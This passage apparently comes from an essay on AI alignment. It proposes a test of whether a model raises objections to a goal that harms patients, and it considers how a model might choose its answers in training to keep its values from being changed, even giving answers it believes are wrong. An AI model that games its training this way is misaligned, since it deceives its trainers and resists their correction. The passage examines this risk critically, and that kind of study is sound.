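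Neither the replay nor the 100 exercises tested whether a model would object to a worthless goal. The hospital case would make a simple test. Researchers could give a model the average wait as its target, along with a plan that lowers the average by delaying the sickest patients, and count how often the model raises the problem before starting.

### Whether a model might protect its values from training

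A model may also form a view about changes to its own ends. Its answers during training affect how it is changed, so it could choose them to influence those changes, as Ruthenis's pacifist refused pills that would have changed him.

A model might do this to protect goals it believes its developers want. But the developers might be trying to change those goals, and the same reasoning could lead the model to preserve bad ones.

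Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but sees that its trainers expect another. If it gives the answer it believes, they will mark it down, and training may make it less inclined to say what it thinks. So it might give the expected answer to keep training from making it less honest.

The AI's developers presumably want it to be honest, so they would not object to the value it was defending. But it would be dishonest to give an answer it thinks is wrong, and unless the trainers read its reasoning, they would see only a model that agreed with them.
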